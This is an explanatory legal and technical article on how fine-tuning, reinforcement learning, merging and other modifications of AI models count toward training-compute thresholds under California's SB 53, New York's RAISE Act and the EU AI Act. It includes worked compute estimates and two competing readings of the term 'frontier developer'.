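# How fine-tuning, distillation and other modifications count toward AI compute thresholds in California, New York and the EU

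## Compute thresholds and the problem of modified models

A compute threshold is a legal test that picks out AI models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California, New York and the European Union use such thresholds to decide which models, and which companies, fall under their rules for advanced AI. Engineers usually measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The legal thresholds range from 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to 10^26 FLOP.

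Compute thresholds are hard to apply because most models go through further training, often by someone other than the original developer. A software company might download a published model and train it on legal documents, and another company might then train that version again. Legislators in California and New York chose to add later training to the model's total compute. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act for models of this type, instead compares the modification with the original. Under its guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model takes on duties of its own if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

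New York's law also once had a rule for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version without that rule on 27 March 2026, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two texts. New York therefore repealed the rule before the act's effective date of 1 January 2027. Many summaries, including Eden's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, predate the amendment and still describe the rule as law.

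### Training compute and why legislators use it

An AI model consists largely of numbers, its parameters or weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a language model, a computer runs text through it, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the parameters a little to reduce the error. The text enters as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it processes, and a common approximation multiplies the two:

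C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any one token, which in some designs are only a fraction of the total), and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the computer calculates how to adjust the parameters.

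Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP. Training it on another 1 billion tokens, a sizeable collection of specialist text, adds 6 × 10^11 × 10^9, or 6 × 10^20, FLOP, which is 1/15,000 of the original compute. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio of added to original compute is the ratio of new to old tokens.

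Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centers a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, which real training runs do not reach, the extra training would take three A100s a week, and the original training would take more than 47,000 of them a week.

Legislators like the measure largely because a company can estimate it before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data it plans to use. A test of the finished model's abilities comes too late for any rule about how to train it safely. Capability also tends to rise with training compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in a model's main training run and its error at predicting text. Lower error usually goes with better performance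 on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler, who work on AI governance, add that a cloud provider can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly spares small firms and university researchers. At 2024 prices, and on an assumption about rental rates that they call rather optimistic, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

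California's law includes some of the same considerations. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's compute-based definitions. The department must consider how early a person can tell whether the law covers them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Modified models make the determination harder to make and to verify, because a modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used.

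Compute is still a rough proxy for risk. It correlates only loosely with prediction error, as does prediction error with capability and capability with risk, and better training methods gradually reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a threshold only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look, and should base most safety measures on evaluations of the model itself.

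### How developers make models and how others change them

Developers now usually train a model in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, selected set of data, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to further adjust the model's parameters.

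Someone other than the original developer can change the model or build on it in several ways:

- Fine-tuning open weights: the modifier downloads parameters that the original developer has published and trains them further on its own or rented computers.
- Fine-tuning through a developer's interface: the modifier uploads training examples, and the original developer's computers carry out the training and keep the resulting weights.
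- Merging: the modifier combines the parameters of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.
- Distillation: the modifier trains one model, the student, on the outputs or internal probabilities of another, the teacher.

Counting operations works better for some of these methods than for others. Fine-tuning open weights is the simplest case, with one original model, one modifier and a measurable amount of added training. When the fine-tuning runs through an interface, the modifier chooses the data but the original developer performs the operations, so it is less clear whose compute it is. Merging takes almost no compute, however much the result differs from the original models. In distillation, the student may be an entirely separate model, in which case the teacher's training was not an earlier stage of the student's.

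### The thresholds and the duties behind them

The California and New York laws share a compute threshold and a set of definitions. The EU has a low threshold for general-purpose models and a higher one for the most advanced of them.

| Law | Training compute | Category of model | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Revenue above $500 million makes a frontier developer a "large" one |
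| New York, amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Same revenue test |
| EU, Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose AI model | The model can generate language, or images or video from text |
| EU, AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk model, by presumption | The provider can contest the presumption |

The 100-billion-parameter model from the example above, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would count as a general-purpose AI model in the EU but fall just short of the presumption of systemic risk. It would have less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations used as the threshold for a frontier model in California and New York. To reach that threshold, its developer would have to train it on about 167 trillion tokens. At the low end, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large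 dataset. The formula gives the same figure for a dataset of about 17 trillion tokens.

The EU's thresholds are less rigid than the states'. The 10^23 figure is only indicative, so a model above it may fall outside the general-purpose category if it lacks generality, and a model below it may fall inside. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below that line as a systemic risk. The state definitions allow no such exceptions. A foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks) is a frontier model if and only if its compute exceeds 10^26 operations, whatever its capabilities.

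The revenue test applies to the developer, not the model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An earlier draft of California's bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*. The test counts all of a corporate group's revenue, not just its revenue from AI, so a bank or retailer that became a frontier developer by modifying a model could immediately count as large. In New York, some duties fall on all frontier developers and others only on large ones, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Some accounts, such as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), wrongly suggest that smaller companies are entirely exempt by presenting the law as applying to large frontier developers.

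Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model and to report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and large frontier developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with the state. Since 2 August 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the models' training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the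 models against theft.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU duties on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The US federal government has tried to displace state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, it had done this through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, not a statute. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also apply only to developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for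 One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Two questions about every modification

Modifying a model raises two separate legal questions: whether the added compute counts toward the model's total, and whether the person who added it acquires duties. The total determines the model's category, but duties have to be assigned to a particular person.

The answers can differ. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the state threshold, and publishes the weights. Another company then applies reinforcement learning that takes 1 × 10^25 operations. If the added compute counts, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. But the added compute is only about 11% of the original, so a rule like the Commission's one-third test would give the second company no duties. The original developer stopped below the threshold and may not know about the later training.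 A law that counted the added compute but used the one-third test to assign duties could therefore leave nobody responsible for a frontier model. The current state laws may leave a similar gap, depending on how one reads their definition of a frontier developer.

Conversely, a modifier can become a provider without changing the model's category. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and a modifier uses another 1.5 × 10^23. The total of 4.5 × 10^23 is far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the model stays in the same category. But the modifier has used more than a third of the original compute, so it becomes a provider under the Commission's criterion, with duties that cover only the modification.

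California's legislature had earlier tried to give fine-tuning its own threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A modifier could have checked both figures from its own records, without knowing how much compute went into the original. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

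Heim and Koessler recommend measuring only pre-training compute, which would exclude all later training. They argue that scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training but not of fine-tuning, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model so many times that measuring each version again would be a heavy burden. The last reason seems to me the strongest, because it holds even if later training comes to use more compute.

 

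Their argument that fine-tuning adds little is weaker, because they also accept that training after the main run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Legislators in California and New York chose to count this later training toward the threshold. Cooley points out that a developer in either state could therefore push a model over the threshold with later training, even if pre-training left it below. It advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law applies to them.

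## Which operations are counted

To compare a model with these thresholds, a company must decide which operations to count. Besides training the model, an AI project uses compute to test models, generate training data and run experiments that fail, and only some of that work improves the final model. Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU has detailed rules for the count, in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

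### The Commission's rules

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, the term covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To find out whether a model passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider must estimate its cumulative training compute, a broader total.

The European Commission asks providers to include in the cumulative total all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives no complete list of operations, because training methods vary widely and change fast. Compute used to generate training data counts if the data are not public, even for samples that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that starts from an existing model's weights, as in fine-tuning, must also include that model's total.

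The Commission lets providers leave out:

- evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behavior) and other purely diagnostic work
- research and failed experiments that help only through the lessons people learn from them
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory
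- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, and the training of a teacher model for distillation.

A provider's estimate must, in the provider's best judgment, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the provider should document its method and assumptions. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the guidelines with an earlier draft, lists the 30% figure among the changes.

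With a margin that wide, a model reported below a threshold may actually exceed it. A reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could mean a true value anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the annex has no rule for an estimate whose margin includes the threshold. The uncertainty is larger for the one-third test, which compares two estimates. If a modifier reports using 20% of the original compute, the true share could be as high as 37%, because the modifier's compute may be 30% higher than reported and the original model's 30% lower.

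### Estimating from hardware and from architecture

Providers may use any method that meets the margin. The annex describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. The architecture-based method multiplies the operations per token by the number of tokens. For most language models, this gives the formula 6 × N × D.

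Suppose a company fine-tunes the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 1 billion tokens, using 64 Nvidia H100 chips for seven hours (25,200 seconds) at 40% utilization. The architecture-based estimate is 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP, as before. The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the hardware-based estimate is 64 × 25,200 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 6%.

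The two figures agree this well only because the company knows its utilization. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research center, reports that language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60% of peak speed. In that range, the same chips and hours could correspond to between 3.2 × 10^20 and 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The Commission assumed 50% when it estimated the compute of two models from the chip-hours on their model cards (technical summaries that developers publish with a model). In this example, 50% would give 8.0 × 10^20 FLOP, a third more than the architecture-based figure.

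The architecture-based method also introduces error, because its simple formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text. The error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. But across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both methods, the two estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation, so a provider near a threshold has some room to choose the method that gives the lower number.

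The annex also applies the two methods to eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. The results range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission uses them to justify its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. One of the eight was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission counted every pass, about 10 trillion tokens. A modifier that trains on a small dataset for several passes would also have to count every pass.

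### Reinforcement learning

Ordinary fine-tuning uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model must first write its attempts. Generating them takes about 2 × N operations per token, and training on them takes the usual 6 × N. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is 8 × N per token, and leaving out generation lowers the count by a quarter. Developers often discard many of the attempts, which makes generation a larger share of the total.

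Suppose a developer gives the 100-billion-parameter model 1 million problems and has it make 64 attempts at each, with an average length of 5,000 tokens. The model writes 320 billion tokens, which takes 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The rest of the count depends on how many attempts the developer trains on:

| Attempts used for training | Updates only (FLOP) | Updates and generation (FLOP) | Reduction if generation is left out |
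|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.92 × 10^23 | 2.56 × 10^23 | 25% |
| Half | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 40% |
| One in eight | 2.4 × 10^22 | 8.8 × 10^22 | 73% |

Generation's share of compute can be far higher when the system searches through many possibilities before each attempt. According to figures from Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. A count that excluded generation would omit 99.8% of that compute.

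The annex does not name reinforcement learning. For the cumulative total, the general rule and the 100-sample example both suggest that all attempts count, including discarded ones. Erben and colleagues also favor counting them, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and would be much less useful for training a different model. The answer is less clear for models without systemic risk, because generating attempts supplies material for the updates but does not itself change any parameters. A modifier could therefore defend the figure in either column of the table as its compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

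Scoring the attempts raises a similar problem because the Commission excludes the compute for training a reward model but has no specific rule on the compute for running it. A reward model as large as the model in training adds roughly another 2 × N operations per token. Scoring takes almost no compute if a short program can check the answers, as with many mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues would count running a fixed reward model but not training it. That also seems the better reading of the Commission's general rule, since the scores directly shape the updates.

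For light modifications, the choice of which operations to count makes little difference. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B went through a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers, which also required running a fixed copy of the model for comparison. Erben and colleagues estimate that the whole stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with some 4 × 10^25 for the original training. But developers now use much more compute after pre-training than they used to. Pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI adds that newer methods, including training for reasoning, can use significant compute that current rules often miss.

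### Discarded runs and other disputed work

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, recommends in its measurement guidance, the *Issue Brief*, leaving out the discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare such experiments to the general progress of the field. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute a developer uses on a project. They argue that narrower rules let developers exclude large parts of the work from the total, though they concede that basic research is hard to assign to any one model.

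The Commission's rules fall somewhere in between. They exclude a failed experiment that only taught the researchers something, but they count a discarded sample because the developer needed it to select the good ones. It is not obvious which rule applies when a company fine-tunes a model ten times with different settings and keeps the best result. If each run uses 4% of the original model's compute, the modification amounts to 4% if only the best run counts, or 40% if all ten do, and only 40% exceeds the one-third threshold. The case for counting all ten runs is stronger than the case for counting a large laboratory's research, because every run clearly belongs to the same modification.

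To save memory during training, developers often delete intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, which is called recomputation. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 × N to 8 × N operations per token but produces the same model. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude these extra operations. Casper and colleagues also object to this exclusion, although counting recomputation would give two identical models different totals. A company that uses the hardware-based method has to exclude the repeated work from its utilization figure.

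Casper and colleagues would not count work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold does not discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose such exceptions because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission exempts safety testing but not safety training.

### Adapters and quantization

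Many modifiers use adapter methods, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leave the original parameters fixed and train a small set of additional ones. This saves a lot of memory but much less compute. The text still has to pass through the whole model, and the error signal usually has to travel back through it. The computer skips only the step that works out how to change the fixed parameters, so each of them takes about four operations per token instead of six. Erben and colleagues give this formula:

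C = (4 × all parameters + 2 × trainable parameters) × tokens

If the company in the fine-tuning example trains 500 million parameters instead of all 100 billion, the run takes about 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 6.0 × 10^20. If the company put only the trainable parameters into the standard formula, it would get 3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1% of the true figure. If it put in all the parameters, it would report 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP. That overestimate is 33% of the reported figure, just outside the Commission's margin.

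Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, usually to make the finished model cheaper to run. It involves little or no further training, so it adds almost nothing to the count. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the quantized version keeps the original model's compute, which fits the Commission's rule on existing weights. The post applies the same reasoning to distilled models, but that is hard to reconcile with the annex, which excludes the teacher's training.

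Developers can also train at lower precision from the start. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed, so a company that uses the hardware-based method must take the peak speed for the precision it trained at. If it measured an 8-bit run's utilization against the 8-bit peak but then multiplied by the 16-bit peak, it would report about half the true compute.

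### Merged models and inherited compute

When a developer merges models, the Commission adds up the compute used to train them. Merging two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore produces a model that counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, even if it is no more capable than either original.

Modifiers often merge models that share an ancestor, and the annex does not specify whether the ancestor's training compute counts once or twice. Suppose two companies each fine-tune the same 6 × 10^24 FLOP model with another 10^23 FLOP, and a third merges the results. The total is 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the shared training counts once and 1.22 × 10^25 if it counts twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting it once, which is surely right, since the training happened only once.

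They depart further from simple addition when a developer builds a larger model from several existing ones. They would count only the compute of the largest, so combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 instead of 10^26. They argue that the combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already have, but acknowledge that a developer could exploit this method by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models. The Commission's rule avoids this loophole but can overstate how capable the combination is.

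Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to make free, openly available models, partly because records of how developers made them are often unreliable. A company that fine-tunes a published model would therefore start its count at zero. They suggest an exception for models that the same developer released shortly before, because the developer could otherwise reset its count by publishing a half-finished model. They recognize that a regulator may want a special rule for open models that have already passed a threshold, but they do not propose one.

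### The state laws' silence on method

California and New York share a definition of a frontier model. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute counted under that definition includes "computing for the original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Both integer and floating-point operations count. The act does not provide an estimating method, a margin of error or a list of exclusions.

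Whether generation counts can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8.4 × 10^25 operations and then applies reinforcement learning, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations for updates and 5 × 10^24 for generating the attempts. The total is 1.04 × 10^26 with generation, which makes the model a frontier model, but 9.9 × 10^25 without it, which does not. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generation, since the method cannot work without it. It is much harder to tell from those words whether discarded runs or the training of a reward model are also included.

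President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, introduced the 10^26 figure and was even vaguer. It left unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. SB 53 counts fine-tuning of any size, provided it is a material modification. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions, it must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and it could use that review to propose a counting method as well.

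### What developers disclose about compute

A modifier depends on what the developer has published to learn the original model's compute. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers rarely report training compute and seldom explain how they calculated it when they do. Of the companies releasing reasoning models at the time, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. Epoch AI had estimates of hardware utilization for only 22 of the models in its dataset.

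The new laws do little to make compute figures public. SB 53's transparency reports must include a model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but need not include its compute. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model must state the estimated compute and how it calculated the figure, but that information goes to the regulator. Where several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months.

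A company that downloads open weights can see how many parameters the model has, and the model card may give the number of training tokens or chip-hours. A company that fine-tunes through a developer's interface often knows only how much text it uploaded. Without knowing the model's size or the hardware used, it can't use either of the Commission's methods unless the developer helps. Orrick expects original providers to consider adding terms on modifications to their licenses. Such terms could also require the developer to give its customers the compute figures.

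## California and New York: adding later training to the total

California's definition of a frontier model clearly adds later training to the compute total. Its definition of a frontier developer is ambiguous, so whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has duties depends on how one reads it. New York copied both definitions.

### The definition of a frontier model

Both definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, and CounselStack's copy matches the wording of the enacted bill. Subdivision (i) defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. It doesn't specify who must do the training, so further training by a company that did not build the model can make it a frontier model.

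The model must first be a foundation model, which AGORA's text defines as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Someone who turns a general model into a narrow tool, such as one that only sorts insurance claims, could argue that the new version is no longer "designed for generality of output" and so falls outside the law, however much compute was used. The argument is weaker for ordinary fine-tuning, which usually keeps most of a model's general abilities.

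The second paragraph of subdivision (i) adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the total. SB 53 does not define "material". The word "other" implies that legislators saw fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples of material modifications, so one could argue that a trivial amount of fine-tuning does not count. This would matter only very close to the threshold. For example, a fine-tuning run of 2 × 10^22 operations would take a model from 9.999 × 10^25 to 1.0001 × 10^26, and the model's legal category would depend on whether that run was material.

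The paragraph ends by limiting the later training to what "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Because the earlier model is "preceding", the modified version is a separate model whose total starts from the earlier model's total. If a company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and a customer trains a copy further, the customer's version has a larger total and the original stays at 9 × 10^25. The earlier model only has to be a foundation model, so the rule also covers training that starts below the threshold. The wording is "a" rather than "its" preceding foundation model, which suggests that the earlier model can come from another company.

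The meaning of "the developer" is less clear, because the section defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "developer" alone. It most naturally means whoever made the version in question. It could also mean the company that did the original training run, but then an outsider's modifications would never count. Any company could take another's model from 9 × 10^25 operations to well above 10^26 without any legal effect, which is hard to reconcile with a rule written to count later training. Under either reading, the original developer's total does not grow when others fine-tune copies of its weights.

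New York's version is in subdivisions 8 and 9 of section 1420 of the General Business Law. Apart from the cross-references, the New York State Senate's text matches California's word for word. New York also has some provisions of its own. The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. It also defines "person", which SB 53 does not, and the definition includes any "group of persons acting in concert".

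### Two readings of "frontier developer"

Under subdivision (h) of the California section, a frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power in training it to meet the specifications in subdivision (i). The text does not make clear whether someone who modifies a model can meet the second condition by counting compute that someone else used.

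On the own-compute reading, a person is a frontier developer only if their own compute exceeds 10^26 operations. On the whole-model reading, the compute already spent on the original model also counts, so anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer.

The wording of subdivision (h) supports the own-compute reading. The subject of "has used" is "the person", and a company that fine-tunes a model has not used the compute that went into the original. The whole-model reading also makes the second part of the definition nearly redundant, because if inherited compute counted, everyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically have used enough. Defenders of that reading can explain "intends to use" as a way to bring developers under the law early, before a model in training has passed 10^26 operations, but this does not explain "has used".

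The best textual argument for the whole-model reading is that subdivision (h) refers to the specifications in all of subdivision (i), including the paragraph that adds the original training run to later modifications of a preceding model. If the total for a fine-tuned model must include the original run, the person who fine-tuned it arguably has to use the same total. But that paragraph would still have a purpose on the own-compute reading, because developers also fine-tune their own models. Under it, a company that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then added 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning could not count the two stages separately.

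The drafting history also points toward counting the developer's own compute. In July 2025, SB 53 covered a "large developer", which the California Assembly summarized as a person who had trained at least one foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. This single test combined the person and the compute, and the summary did not mention later training. By September, legislators had split the test into separate definitions of the model and the developer, and had added the clause on later training only to the model's definition. The phrase "the person has used" looks like a remnant of the July test.

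The California Assembly's analysis of the September text describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and has "access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". A company with a modest budget for fine-tuning does not have that access. However, a committee analysis does not bind a court, and its author may not have been thinking of companies that modify existing models.

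### What each reading is good for

SB 53's findings support a narrow reading of "frontier developer". The legislature wanted to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it expected that those companies' models might need more legislation later. When the Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier developer, it must aim to cover developers who are "themselves at the frontier". The own-compute reading fits that aim. It is also easier to apply, because a company can check its own records without knowing how much compute the original developer used.

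The case for the whole-model reading is that it leaves someone responsible for every frontier model and makes the threshold harder to avoid. Suppose two companies agree to share the training of one model, and each uses 6 × 10^25 operations. At 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, the model is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26. The two could even be subsidiaries of one parent, since SB 53 counts affiliates together for the revenue test but has no similar rule for compute. New York could argue that the two companies were a group acting in concert and therefore a single person. California would have to rely on a general clause in SB 53 that requires courts to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes.

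The two readings give different results for two hypothetical modifiers, B and C, who each train another company's model further:

| Modifier | Original model (operations) | Added (operations) | New total (operations) | Whole-model reading | Own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | 2.0001 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| C | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |

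B has added 0.005% to the original compute. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the added training would cost about $7,000 and the original training $140 million. The original developer is a frontier developer on either reading and already has duties for its own version, so the own-compute reading leaves only B's changes uncovered.

If the whole-model reading is right, the consequences for B depend mainly on its size. A small company would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and, if its changes were substantial, publish a transparency report. In both states, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. In California, an employee could still sue a small frontier developer under the act's whistleblower provisions.

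A bank or retailer with more than $500 million in revenue would have many more duties for the same $7,000 of training. It would have to publish a risk framework and regularly send both states summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of the model. In New York it would also have to pay a share of the regulator's costs. Some of these duties would apply even if the company used the model only internally, because a developer doesn't have to deploy a model to be covered. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this result, which is the best practical argument against the whole-model reading.

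C's case is the best argument against the own-compute reading. C turned an uncovered model into a frontier model for about $14 million at the same prices, but its own compute is only a fifth of the threshold. The original developer is not a frontier developer either, because it stopped at 9 × 10^25 and never intended to go further. Under the own-compute reading, a model that plainly meets the definition of a frontier model therefore has no frontier developer.

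Almost nothing in either act would apply to C's model. The duties to publish reports and disclose incidents apply to frontier developers, as does California's ban on retaliating against employees who raise safety concerns. The definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only risks from what a frontier developer does with a frontier model, so C's model could not create such a risk in the legal sense, however dangerous it was. Members of the public could still report some incidents to the state, for example if someone stole the model's weights and a death resulted.

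A rule between the two readings would handle both cases better. It would make a person a frontier developer if their training took a model over the threshold, which would cover C but not B. The current wording does not easily support such a rule, because "has used" refers to an amount of compute, and C did not use that amount.

### What lawyers have written

Law firms and policy groups mostly describe the definition of a frontier model accurately but don't discuss the problem in the definition of a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the threshold covers "cumulative compute" from initial training and later modifications, but it describes frontier developers simply as entities that trained, or started to train, a frontier model. This omits the requirement about the compute the person has used. Without that requirement, B would be covered. Davis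 Polk (2026) also includes training applied to a preceding foundation model in the total but does not discuss whose compute makes a person a frontier developer.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) comes closest to taking a side. It advises an organization that uses frontier models to ask whether "its current training" exceeds, or is intended to exceed, 10^26 operations. B and C would both answer no. It also lists activities that do not make a company a frontier developer, such as using, hosting or licensing someone else's model or building applications on it, but the list does not include fine-tuning. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them, which makes sense only if it might.

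These four accounts are weak evidence of what the law means, because none of them sets out the two readings or argues for one. The text and drafting history seem to favor the own-compute reading. A court considering C's model might still hesitate to adopt it, because so much of the act would then not apply. For a modifier with more than $500 million in revenue, the cautious course is to assume that the whole-model reading could prevail, because only large frontier developers risk civil penalties.

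### Substantially modified versions

Both acts also have a test for modifications that does not depend on compute. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer is large, the report must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments for that model or version and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part. The developer can provide the required information in a system card or model card.

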